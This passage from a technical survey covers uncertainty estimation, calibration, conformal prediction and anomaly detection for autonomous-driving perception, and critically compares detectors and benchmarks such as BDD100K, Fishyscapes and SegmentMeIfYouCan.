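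The evidential detector seems to reverse this pattern. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues trained it on KITTI and tested it, without adaptation, on nuScenes and on MUSES, a driving dataset with severe weather. AUROC here is the probability that a wrong box has higher uncertainty than a correct one, with uncertainty measured as the entropy of the edge positions.

| | KITTI | nuScenes | MUSES |
|---|---|---|---|
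| Mean average precision, standard YOLOv8 | 91.0% | 17.8% | 6.1% |
| Mean average precision, evidential | 86.3% | 17.3% | 6.7% |
| AUROC for wrong boxes, standard YOLOv8 | 79.1% | 88.5% | 82.8% |
| AUROC for wrong boxes, evidential | 94.4% | 97.9% | 98.2% |

The uncertainty separated correct from incorrect boxes best, with an AUROC of 98.2%, on the dataset where perception had almost completely failed. The mean average precision there was 6.7%, which means that the detector missed most cars and pedestrians, buried the correct boxes among false ones, or both. The AUROC can still be high because it includes only the boxes that the detector drew and leaves out the objects it missed.

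The same selection affects the older study. When Feng and colleagues moved their detectors from BDD100K to Lyft, another driving dataset, mean average precision for cars and people dropped from about 41% to 6%, while the box-uncertainty scores hardly changed. They suspect those scores held steady because they scored only boxes with an IoU of at least 0.7. Within BDD100K, box uncertainty from most methods barely helped tell correct detections from false ones, so the evidential detector's strong AUROC needs to be confirmed on other detectors and larger training sets.

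### Pedestrians without a box

The detector draws no box around the person in the dark coat, so there is no class entropy, variance or evidence score for that person. An ensemble helps only if at least one member draws a box. If none does, the whole chain outputs an empty road with no uncertainty. This is the most serious gap for a safety mechanism because missing a pedestrian is the worst failure.

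Some uses of uncertainty could make a detector miss more objects. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024) sets thresholds automatically so that a detector can discard unreliable boxes. This reduces braking for objects that aren't there, but discarding an uncertain box that contains a real person creates a miss. A car should probably keep an uncertain box and slow down.

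*A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) uses earlier images to identify possible missed detections. It calculates the average movement of a pedestrian's previous boxes and places a hypothetical box where the next one should be. If the detector draws no box there, the method treats the gap as suspicious. This can bridge a short gap in detection, but it cannot help with a pedestrian the network never detected, because it needs earlier boxes.

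Other researchers train a second network, the monitor, to predict from the detector's internal features whether it has missed an object. They run the detector on labelled images, mark each image in which it missed something, and train the monitor to recognise those images. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) combines features from four layers of a camera detector. On BDD100K with Faster R-CNN, its monitor flagged 97% of the images with a missed object.

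Despite the high failure recall, the AUROC was only 0.72, against 0.70 for a monitor trained on the detector's confidence scores. Keser and Knoll do not give the false alarm rate, but their other figures imply that about 69% of the alarms were correct. One missed vehicle or person anywhere in an image counts as an error, so images with errors may be common in BDD100K, and a monitor that flagged nearly every image could score similarly.

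*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) reports the false alarms in full for a lidar detector on nuScenes. It counts only road users up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side, which is closer to what a braking decision needs. In 918 of 6,019 test frames (15%), the detector missed at least one of these road users. The paper's monitor summarises the detector's internal activity over four frames spanning 1.5 seconds.

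| Monitor | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's highest confidence score | 0.44 | 96% |
| Learned, one frame | 0.69 | 82% |
| Learned, four frames | 0.70 | 76% |

The confidence score did worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because crowded scenes contain more objects to miss but also more that are easy to detect, which raise the frame's highest score. The learned monitor is better but far from usable as an alarm that brakes the car. At 95% recall it would flag about 4,740 of the 6,019 frames, and only 18% of those alarms would be correct, hardly more than the 15% from flagging frames at random. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight supervisory signal, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

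Computing time is no obstacle to this approach. Summarising the activity took less than a millisecond on a fast desktop graphics card, and the final prediction took 0.16 milliseconds on a CPU. But the alarm applies to the whole frame and does not locate the missed person. *Uncertainty Meets Diversity* (2025) goes further with a network that predicts how many objects a detector has missed, but the network works on indoor scenes and is used to choose images for labelling.

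Locating a missed object requires uncertainty estimates for locations as well as for boxes. Some detectors first produce a heatmap that scores every point of the image as a possible object centre. *EvCenterNet* (Nallapareddy, Sirohi and colleagues, 2023) estimates evidential uncertainty for the heatmap itself, so a point can be uncertain even if no box appears there. An occupancy map also covers locations without boxes, by dividing the ground around the car into cells and estimating whether each is free or occupied. The planner can then require positive evidence that the lane is free, and a pedestrian without a box may still show up as a cell without that evidence.

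Evidential versions of such overhead maps are still rare. *NRSeg* (2025) explains that earlier ones handled a single category at a time, because the method requires mutually exclusive classes and a piece of road can be both drivable and part of a lane marking. This matters less for a monitor, since a cell cannot be both free and occupied. The harder problem is that the map also comes from a trained network, which can assign high evidence to free road where a person in a dark coat is standing. A developer would have to measure how often that happens.

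## Calibrated probabilities and conformal guarantees

A confidence score can support a safety argument only if it corresponds to a known error rate. When a detector gives 100 boxes a confidence of 0.9, about 90 of them should be right. Calibration methods check this agreement and adjust the scores to improve it. With conformal prediction, the developer chooses an error rate and the software widens each box enough to meet it. Both learn their corrections from labelled images, so the results hold only while the scenes on the road resemble those images.

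### Calibration error and temperature scaling

To measure calibration, an engineer runs the network on labelled images, sorts its predictions into bins by confidence, and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of all predictions in the bin × |share correct − average confidence|)

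Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions, grouped by confidence into two bins. The first bin holds 600 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 85% of them are correct. The second holds 400 with an average confidence of 0.60, and 55% of them are correct. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.10 in the first bin and 0.05 in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Such overconfidence is common. Henne and colleagues link it to the growing depth and size of networks and to batch normalisation, a standard training technique.

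The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax function. The developer picks the T that makes the correct labels of a held-out dataset most probable. For the logits 8, 2 and 1 from the earlier example, the confidence is 0.997 at T = 1 and 0.93 at T = 2.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the network's predictions, because the largest logit stays the largest. For a binary score, it also keeps the images in the same order, so the AUROC for detecting wrong predictions doesn't change. Calibration lets the developer interpret a threshold of 0.9, but this kind of rescaling doesn't help a monitor separate good outputs from bad ones. A network that is right 80% of the time and gives every image a confidence of 0.8 has an ECE of zero, yet its scores can't be used to identify which predictions are wrong.

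### Calibrating a detector

An object detector's accuracy is hard to define because it would have to count every place where the detector correctly drew no box. *Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation* (Küppers, Haselhoff and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct. A box is correct if it has the right class and its IoU with the true box exceeds a set threshold. The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) compares confidence with precision in each bin of detections.

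In *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020), Küppers and colleagues also want confidence to match precision at every position and box size, because a detector may be well calibrated in the middle of the image but overconfident at the edges. In an artificial example, ordinary calibration reduced the average calibration error but increased the error at the centre. Checking this takes a lot of data. The paper divides confidence, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height into five ranges each, which makes 3,125 bins.

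D-ECE ignores how well a correct box fits. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) proposes a localisation-aware error that compares confidence with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. If a bin has an average confidence of 0.8, a precision of 0.9 and an average IoU of 0.75, the detector is underconfident by D-ECE (0.8 against 0.9) but overconfident by the newer measure (0.8 against 0.675). A confidence score calibrated to this product is harder to use in a safety argument, because a low value can mean either that there may be no person there or that a person is there but the box fits loosely.

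Neither measure includes missed objects. Suppose there are 100 pedestrians, and the detector draws 60 boxes, each with a confidence of 0.95, of which 57 are correct. Its D-ECE is zero, although it missed 43 pedestrians. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) recommends measures that cover what the detector treats as background as well as its correct and false boxes.

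### The self-aware detection benchmark

Oksuz and colleagues built a benchmark in which a detector must also accept or reject each whole image. For the driving version, they trained detectors on nuImages and tested them on 45,000 images from BDD100K, on versions of those images with added fog, blur or noise, and on 110,000 out-of-distribution images that contained no road users from the training classes.

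With Faster R-CNN, scoring each image by the average uncertainty (1 minus confidence) of its three most confident boxes separated driving images from foreign pictures with an AUROC of 97.3%. Summing the uncertainty of all the boxes gave only 27.1%, probably because images contain many low-confidence boxes that match no object.

The high AUROC partly reflects the choice of out-of-distribution images. An empty country road may appear as out-of-distribution as a photograph of a flower. As in the nuScenes study of missed road users, a few confident boxes also do not show that the detector found every road user.

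A simple linear correction reduced the localisation-aware calibration error of Faster R-CNN on BDD100K from 26.5% to 9.8%. In the complete benchmark, this error was 9.5% on normal images and 7.2% on corrupted ones, so calibration seemed to improve in bad conditions. But detection error, which combines false boxes, missed objects and poor placement, rose from 73.1% to 83.0%. The detector could reject the most heavily corrupted images, which may partly explain the better calibration. A developer who monitored only calibration error would have missed the decline in detection performance.

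### Pitfalls in comparing calibration methods

Some researchers add a calibration term to the training loss instead of correcting the scores afterwards. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (2023) reports that its loss beat strong calibration baselines on familiar and shifted data, including driving images. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues dispute such comparisons on several grounds.

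One problem is that earlier studies fitted the competing correction on a different dataset from the one they tested on. Kuzucu and colleagues repeated this with a detector trained on COCO. The detector's D-ECE was 12.8% without correction, 14.2% with a correction fitted on another image dataset, and 1.3% with one fitted on held-out COCO images. The same correction can therefore remove most of the error or increase it, depending on the dataset used to fit it.

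The confidence threshold can also change how calibration methods rank. Many studies calculate D-ECE only for boxes with confidence above 0.30. Cal-DETR, a training-time method, ranked first at that threshold but below simple temperature scaling at all the others.

Kuzucu and colleagues also tested two more flexible corrections. Platt scaling multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, while isotonic regression can fit any curve that never decreases. They fitted both on clear images from Cityscapes, a dataset of German and other European streets, and measured the gap between a box's confidence and its IoU.

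| | Clear images | Corrupted images | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 20.3% | 21.4% | 18.5% |
| Training loss from *Bridging Precision and Confidence* | 23.8% | 28.1% | 24.7% |
| Platt scaling | 9.6% | 17.7% | 11.3% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.0% | 16.4% | 10.0% |

The corrections kept most of their benefit in fog but much less of it on corrupted images. This result is good evidence for trying a correction that takes little compute before retraining a network. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of tiny figures in infrared drone images, concludes that training-time calibration is still worthwhile only if it targets something that later rescaling can't recover.

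No correction of this kind recovers missed objects. Co-DETR, the best-calibrated detector in the comparison by Kuzucu and colleagues, still missed 22.7% of the objects in its COCO test images.

### An error bound for each situation

A single calibration curve averages over conditions as different as sunshine and fog. Uncertainty wrappers, developed at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, instead estimate an error probability for each kind of situation. A wrapper treats the network as a black box and uses a decision tree to split situations by factors such as rain, darkness and dirt on the lens, until each final group, or leaf, contains situations with similar error rates. A separate scope model checks whether the car is still where the network was meant to work, for example in Germany.

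Each leaf gets an upper bound on its error probability, calculated from labelled cases that the developer didn't use to build the tree. The bound depends on the number of cases as well as the number of errors. If a leaf contains n independent cases and no errors, the bound at 99.9% confidence is:

error probability ≤ 1 − 0.001^(1/n)

Even if the network has never failed in a situation, the lowest error probability a wrapper can report for it is 3.4% with 200 cases and 0.7% with 1,000. A wrapper therefore can't report a very low error probability for a rare situation.

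In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested the method on traffic signs. They used 1,307 real image series of German signs, taken from approaching cars, and added nine simulated problems, including rain, haze and a steamed-up lens, in combinations based on weather records and street locations. Each leaf had at least 200 calibration images.

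The network misclassified 7.9% of the images in series of ten. A majority vote over the images seen so far reduced the error rate to 5.6% on average, and to 3.7% by the tenth image. An error probability is also needed for the vote, but it can't be calculated by multiplying those of the individual images, because the same fog can affect all of them and so their errors aren't independent. For three images with an 8% error probability each, multiplying would give about 0.05%.

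The time-series wrapper uses a second tree with extra factors, such as how many predictions from earlier images match the vote and how certain those predictions were. The table compares it with simpler rules. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and the last column shows the part of the score caused by understating the error probability. Lower values are better for both.

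| Method | Brier score | Part due to overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single image, ordinary wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
| Vote, probabilities multiplied | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Vote, lowest probability in the series | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Vote, highest probability in the series | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote, time-series wrapper | 0.0356 | 0 |

The time-series wrapper gave an error bound of 0.72% for 65.9% of cases. This is the most useful result for a safety argument because the bound has a stated confidence and applies to a recognisable set of situations. But 200 images in a leaf could come from only 20 approaches to a sign, and a bound that treats the images as independent is too optimistic. The study also used simulated weather and left out the scope model. In a car, sensors would have to measure the scene factors, and if they failed to recognise fog, the wrapper would apply the bound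 for clear weather.

### Split conformal prediction

Calibration also applies to box positions. A 95% interval for a car's position should contain the true position 95% of the time. *Can We Trust You?* (Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2019) found that the intervals of a lidar detector for driving matched the observed frequencies only after recalibration. Split conformal prediction provides intervals with guaranteed average coverage, however poor the network's own uncertainty estimates are.

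Suppose a developer has a calibration set of n labelled pedestrians that the network didn't train on. The developer calculates a score for each one, such as the distance in pixels between the predicted and true left edge, and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. A new pedestrian also has a score, but it is unknown. If the new case is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 cases is equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. The chance that the new score is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score is therefore at least k ÷ (n + 1).

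To cover the true edge with a probability of at least 1 − α, the developer chooses:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 999 cases and α = 0.1, k is 900. If the 900th smallest error is 14 pixels, the software adds 14 pixels on each side of every predicted left edge, and the interval contains the true edge with at least 90% probability. A worse network has larger errors and gets wider intervals, but the guarantee stays the same. The method needs at least 9 cases for 90% coverage, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%, because with fewer cases k is larger than n.

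The same ranking can set a monitor's alarm threshold. With scores from 999 normal images, setting the threshold at the 990th smallest score limits the average false alarm rate to 1%. To guarantee failure recall instead, the developer would need scores from perception failures. With 999 failures, a threshold low enough to flag 900 of them would flag the next failure with a probability of at least 90%, provided it is exchangeable with the collected ones. The false alarm rate could then be very high.

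### Conformal boxes on driving data

*Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle et al., 2024) applies conformal prediction to whole bounding boxes. If each of a box's four edges has 90% coverage, all four together may have as little as 60%, so the method widens the interval for each edge. Each class also has its own calibration scores, and a detector that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist would use the wrong ones. The method therefore first produces a set of possible classes that contains the true one with 99% probability, then uses the widest interval that any class in the set requires.

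They compared three kinds of interval on BDD100K, using detectors trained on everyday photographs. The first has a fixed width for each class and edge. The second widens when five detectors disagree about the edge, and the third uses extra network outputs trained to predict upper and lower limits. The table shows the average width of an edge's interval and the share of true boxes covered. Both are averaged over six classes of road user and come from a test with a simple correction for the four edges.

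| Interval | Average width | All | Small objects | Medium objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width | 51 pixels | 91.3% | 99.9% | 96.8% | 76.6% |
| Scaled by disagreement | 64 pixels | 90.8% | 87.4% | 89.9% | 93.0% |
| Predicted limits | 52 pixels | 90.9% | 97.8% | 94.5% | 80.0% |

All three met the 90% target overall, but the fixed-width intervals covered almost every small object and missed nearly a quarter of the large ones, which are often the closest to the car. Scaling the intervals by disagreement corrected most of this imbalance but made them wider. The intervals are also large compared with a pedestrian. An interval of 51 pixels extends about 26 pixels on each side of an edge, so a person 40 pixels wide would have an outer box about 91 pixels wide.

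Reliable coverage requires the extra width. In a separate test on COCO, Timans and colleagues took 90% intervals from an ensemble of five detectors without a conformal correction. These intervals were only 12 pixels wide on average and covered 21% of the true boxes.

### What 90% coverage leaves out

The guarantee covers only objects that the detector found. Timans and colleagues matched each true box to a predicted one with an IoU of at least 0.5, which excluded missed objects and badly misplaced boxes. If a detector finds 80 of 100 pedestrians and its intervals cover 90% of those, the car has a reliable box for 72 of the 100.

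Coverage is also an average over all conditions. Suppose a car records eight-ninths of its frames by day, with 95% coverage, and one-ninth at night, with 50%:

8/9 × 95% + 1/9 × 50% = 90%

The guarantee is an average over all inputs, so it holds even though half the boxes at night are wrong. Timans and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the data. The guarantee also averages over possible sets of calibration cases, so the coverage obtained with any one set can differ from the target. With 1,000 cases, the true coverage of a 90% interval is typically between about 88% and 92%, and with 10,000 it is between about 89.5% and 90.5%.

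Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail on the road. If the same car records half its frames at night in winter, average coverage falls to 72.5%, even though the network, the intervals and the kinds of scene are unchanged. Timans and colleagues split each dataset at random, so their calibration and test images came from the same mix of scenes. Their results confirm that the method works when exchangeability holds, but they don't show what happens in a new city or after a camera change.

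### Conformal methods for changing conditions

If the developer knows which conditions matter, group-conditional methods can calibrate each one separately. With 999 cases, of which 111 are from night drives, the night interval would use the 101st smallest of those 111 errors. Coverage would then be at least 90% by day and at night, whatever the share of night driving. Timans and colleagues do this for object classes. The car has to recognise the group while driving, and each group needs enough cases. Five kinds of weather, three light levels and three object sizes would split the 999 cases into 45 groups of about 22 each. The method also can't guarantee coverage for a group that nobody thought to define, such as people in dark coats behind parked vans.

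Weighted conformal methods can adjust existing calibration data to a new mix of scenes. Each case gets a weight:

weight = how common such a scene is on the road ÷ how common it is in the calibration data

In the winter example, a night case gets a weight of 4.5 and a day case about 0.56. The software then finds the error that covers 90% of the total weight, including the weight of the new case, instead of 90% of the cases. The developer must know or estimate how the mix has changed, and the relation between images and correct boxes must stay the same. If the calibration data contain no snow, the developer cannot use weights to estimate how large the errors in snow would be.

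Adaptive methods need no description of the shift, because they react to errors as they occur. After each case, the software updates the error rate that it uses to set the interval:

new α = old α + γ × (target error rate − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the true edge fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets how fast α adjusts. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.009 and widens the next interval, while a success raises α by 0.001. Over a long drive, the share of misses approaches 10% even if conditions keep changing.

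To correct its intervals while driving, the car has to know whether each one was right, but it has no labels for the pedestrians it sees. It could use the box from a later, closer view of the same person in place of the true box, although that box comes from the same network. The correction also comes after the errors, so the first pedestrians the car detects in a fog bank still get intervals suited to clear air.

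## Finding unknown objects on the road

Anomaly segmentation marks the parts of a camera image or lidar scan that belong to no known class, such as a deer or a crate in the lane. It builds on semantic segmentation, in which a network gives every pixel a class such as road, car or person. The anomaly detector adds an anomaly score for every pixel, so it can flag an object even if the object detector drew no box around it. It is less suited to the pedestrian in the dark coat, who belongs to a known class.

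Most camera-based research starts from networks trained on Cityscapes and treats the dataset's 19 benchmark classes as known. A sofa on the road therefore counts as an anomaly, but a car in an unusual colour does not.

### From pixel scores to pasted objects

The simplest design computes softmax confidence, Mahalanobis distance or a similar score for each pixel. These scores often indicate an anomaly along the border between two known classes, which can produce thin lines of false anomalies around ordinary objects. At a kerb, for example, the network may give road and pavement a probability of 0.5 each, so its confidence is as low as it might be on an unfamiliar object.

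Mask-based networks propose whole regions and assign a class to each. *RbA* (2022), short for "rejected by all", gives a pixel a high anomaly score when the pixel scores low for every known class. A pixel on the kerb should get a low anomaly score because it partly fits both road and pavement. In the paper's example images, two competing methods flagged people and bicycles as anomalies, but RbA did not. The method fails when an unknown object scores high for a known class, for instance when the network labels a chair as a vehicle.

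Reconstruction methods generate a picture of the scene from the network's class labels and compare it with the camera image. If the network labelled a sofa as a car, the generated picture shows a car, and the difference reveals the sofa. The comparison has to ignore harmless differences, such as the car's colour. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) describes this step as the main limit of such methods. A road-only variant erases patches of road and fills them in from the surrounding surface. An obstacle disappears from the filled-in patch, so it stands out in the comparison.

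Outlier exposure, or training on sample anomalies, often uses objects cut from everyday photographs and pasted into street scenes. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) warns that pasted objects often have an unnatural orientation and lighting that doesn't match the scene. A detector can learn to recognize these signs of pasting, which won't help it find a real crate on the road. Accuracy on known classes can again fall sharply. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019), adding a class for unknown objects lowered the network's mean IoU on Cityscapes from 80.3% to 70.4%.

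### The camera benchmarks

Fishyscapes has three parts. Blum and colleagues made Static by pasting objects from 12 classes, including dogs, sofas and boats, into Cityscapes images and adding synthetic fog to some images. Web works the same way but uses new objects from the internet every three months, so developers can't tune a detector to them. Lost & Found consists of real photographs from an older dataset, whose makers placed objects on German streets and car parks. Blum and colleagues removed the scenes in which the "hazard" was a child or a bicycle, because Cityscapes already contains both.

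SegmentMeIfYouCan has two tracks. RoadAnomaly21 contains web photographs with 26 kinds of anomaly, from animals to unusual vehicles, anywhere in the picture. RoadObstacle21 contains 31 kinds of object, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps, placed on roads in Switzerland and Germany. Chan and colleagues added this second track partly because it can be unclear which class an object belongs to, such as whether a van or a rickshaw is a car, whereas any object on the road ahead is an obstacle.

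These benchmarks label anomalous areas without separating neighbouring objects. *OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) therefore relabels three of the test sets so that each sheep in a flock, for example, is marked as a separate object.

| Test set | Origin of the anomalies | Test images | Separate objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Staged | 275 | 439 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Web photographs | 100 | 739 |
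| RoadObstacle21 | Staged | 412 | 557 |
| OoDIS (all three) | Mixed | 787 | 1,735 |

The organisers keep the test labels private to make overfitting harder. They rank methods mainly by average precision (AP), the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over all detection rates. Random scores have an AP equal to the share of all pixels that are anomalous, which is 0.3% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found.

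Fishyscapes Web provides some evidence that detectors react to how objects are pasted into images. Between March and June 2019, Blum and colleagues improved how they blended the objects in. One detector, which measures how common a pixel's features are in the training data, fell from 78.9% to 41.9% AP. The objects had changed too, so the blending may explain only part of the drop. However, the detector with the extra class improved slightly on the same images, so the new objects weren't harder for every method.

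### Pixel scores then and now

When the Fishyscapes benchmark launched, softmax confidence had an average precision of 1.8% on Lost & Found. The best method reached 34.3%, but at the threshold that caught 95% of anomalous pixels, it also wrongly flagged 47% of normal ones.

Recent papers report much higher figures. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an AP of 75.0% as the highest among the methods it compares. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports raising the score of an existing mask-based detector from 46.0% to 69.5% on the validation images. Both use models trained with images and text. *OoDDINO* (2025) had already reported 93.1%.

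These results can't be ranked against each other. *OoDDINO* reports 40.3% for plain softmax confidence on Lost & Found, compared with 1.8% in the original test and 5.6% in Chan and colleagues' test on the validation images, so the underlying network, the images or both must differ. Detection has clearly improved since 2019, but these figures don't show by how much.

### Obstacles missed

A pixel score also gives large objects more weight because they contain more pixels, so Chan and colleagues count whole obstacles as well. An obstacle counts as found if its IoU with the flagged region exceeds the overlap requirement. This version of IoU doesn't penalise a region for covering two neighbouring obstacles at once. The table shows launch results for 388 labelled obstacles in 327 images at the most lenient overlap requirement, 25%.

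| Method | Pixel AP | Obstacles missed | False regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 15.7% | 255 | 1,494 |
| Feature density | 0.8% | 145 | 10,972 |
| Reconstruction of the whole scene | 37.2% | 286 | 743 |
| Road-only reconstruction | 52.6% | 79 | 580 |
| Training on sample anomalies | 85.1% | 136 | 151 |

The detector with the best pixel score still missed 136 of the 388 obstacles, or 35%. With a 75% overlap requirement, it missed 247. Road-only reconstruction missed far fewer but flagged almost four times as many false regions, nearly two per image.

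For each method, Chan and colleagues chose the threshold that best balanced pixel precision and recall on the labelled test images. At a threshold that catches 95% of obstacle pixels, the best detector also flags 0.8% of normal road pixels. Because normal road fills 39% of the average image and obstacles only 0.12%, wrongly flagged pixels would outnumber correctly flagged ones by almost three to one.

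Later detectors do better on RoadObstacle21. The object-level F1 score penalizes both missed obstacles and false regions, and is averaged over overlap requirements from 25% to 75%. The best score at launch was 54.2%. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* lists the mask-based detector Mask2Anomaly at 69.8% and reports further gains from its own method. If misses and false regions were equally common, an F1 of 70% would mean the detector still missed three obstacles in ten.

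Progress on one track also doesn't guarantee progress on the other. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025) beat Mask2Anomaly's F1 by almost 13 percentage points on RoadAnomaly21 but trailed it on RoadObstacle21, which better represents what a car has to avoid.

### Small and distant objects

Results on the OoDIS benchmark show that detection depends strongly on object size. Its average precision (AP) is calculated over objects instead of pixels and averaged over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%. UGainS, the best of the three methods in the benchmark's launch test, starts from RbA's anomaly scores and outlines each object with a general-purpose segmentation model.

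| Size of the object in the image | UGainS | Mask2Anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 pixels | 8.5% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 pixels | 34.4% | 30.3% |
| Over 10,000 pixels | 17.4% | 32.2% |

In an image from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a box 40 centimetres wide and high covers about 1,020 pixels at 25 metres and 210 at 55 metres. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 55 metres to stop even if it brakes immediately at 7 m/s², so the detector has to find the box while it is still in the smallest and hardest size group.

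When drawing boxes around anomalies, UGainS had an average recall of 41%, even though it drew 12 boxes per image and images had an average of 2.2 real objects. Nekrasov and colleagues conclude that it overlooked most objects. This is a little too harsh, because the average includes very strict overlap requirements. A box that overlaps a crate by 60% counts as a miss under most of these requirements, but it might be good enough for braking.

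Detectors also perform poorly in crowded scenes. RoadAnomaly21 includes flocks of dozens of sheep, and detectors often merge neighbouring animals into one region. This hardly matters for an emergency stop, but a planner that has to predict where each animal will go needs a separate region for each one.

### Unknown objects in lidar scans

A lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points, so detectors that use lidar score points instead of pixels. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) presents 70 sequences recorded with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras. In 68 sequences, the team placed objects such as chairs and surfboards on quiet roads. The other two show objects the team came across in normal traffic, including a bucket on a highway. Validation uses 19 of the sequences, and the private test uses the other 51, which contain 8,022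 scans.

They then adapted five methods to a mask-based lidar network. An object counts as found if the overlap exceeds 50%.

| Method | Normal points flagged at 95% detection | Point AP | Objects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three networks | 58% | 5.2% | 17% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 82% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Highest logit | 81% | 1.0% | 26% |
| Extra class for unlabelled objects | 79% | 3.9% | 18% |
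| RbA | 100% | 0.8% | 24% |

Even the method with the highest recall missed about 74 of every 100 objects. Its other scores imply that it reported roughly 90 false objects for each correct one, compared with about 12 for the ensemble. A typical scan has around 100,000 points, a few dozen of them anomalous. To catch 95% of those, the ensemble would also flag about 58,000 normal points.

The network often assigned large anomalies to a known class with high confidence. In one example, it labelled a chair on the road as a vehicle. The benchmark counts this as a failure, although a car would probably brake for a chair-sized vehicle too. Labelling a crate as road is far more dangerous, but the object scores count both errors the same way.

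The table shows first attempts, and the results vary with the choice of sequences. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that, at the same detection rate, the ensemble flagged only 37% of normal points on the validation sequences. That paper and *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) propose methods designed for lidar, so the table does not show the limit of current methods.

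The test's 50-metre range is a more lasting limitation. Nekrasov and colleagues labelled anomalies up to 150 metres away but score only those within 50 metres, because the main training dataset has no labels beyond that. A car travelling at 100 km/h cannot stop in time for an object it first detects at 50 metres.

### A new city or camera

Anomaly detectors also react to scenes that look different from their training data, even when every object in them is familiar. Chan and colleagues found that methods based on the statistics of Cityscapes did badly on RoadObstacle21, which contains many road surfaces that Cityscapes lacks. The feature-density method in the table of missed obstacles marked about 34 false regions per image. Chan and colleagues excluded 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather, such as snowstorms, from their launch results because these differed too much from the training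 data. *ATTA* (2023) likewise found that earlier detectors often mistook changes in weather, lighting and road condition for anomalies.

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of a new dataset using ordinary driving images, rather than the small photographs of Henriksson's earlier experiments. They took three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and calculated a Mahalanobis distance for each pixel from its class probabilities. They then removed the label from any pixel whose distance exceeded a threshold. A stricter threshold should leave fewer errors but also fewer labelled pixels.

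They defined risk as 1 minus the IoU between predicted and true classes. As example requirements, they set a maximum risk of 15% and required the network to label at least 50% of the pixels. The table shows how many pixels each network could label at 15% risk.

| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab, small | DeepLab, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation, Germany | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360 validation, Karlsruhe | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
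| A2D2, south-east Germany | 0.3% | 0.01% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.07% |

On Cityscapes, the large DeepLab network started with a risk of 19% and met the limit after rejecting just over 1% of its pixels. On the American images, it started at 43%. Rejecting half the pixels would lower the risk to about 29%, so the distance helped to find errors, but reaching 15% required rejecting almost the whole image. A stricter threshold sometimes increased PSPNet's risk because it removed more correct pixels than wrong ones.

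Henriksson and colleagues conclude that the method can drastically reduce risk even on unseen datasets, at the expense of discarding pixels. That is a fair summary of the KITTI-360 results, but on BDD100K the method discards so many pixels that the car would have no usable picture of the road. The results are also a best case, because the researchers varied the threshold separately for each image, which they acknowledge a car can't do while driving.

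Besides the new location, camera angle and labeling may contribute to the measured error. Some BDD100K cameras don't face straight ahead, and A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025) separates some of these causes by providing test images from the same domain, a different domain and a different sensor, in both normal and low light. Laskar and colleagues found that current methods still need to improve, especially on new domains and on small and large objects.

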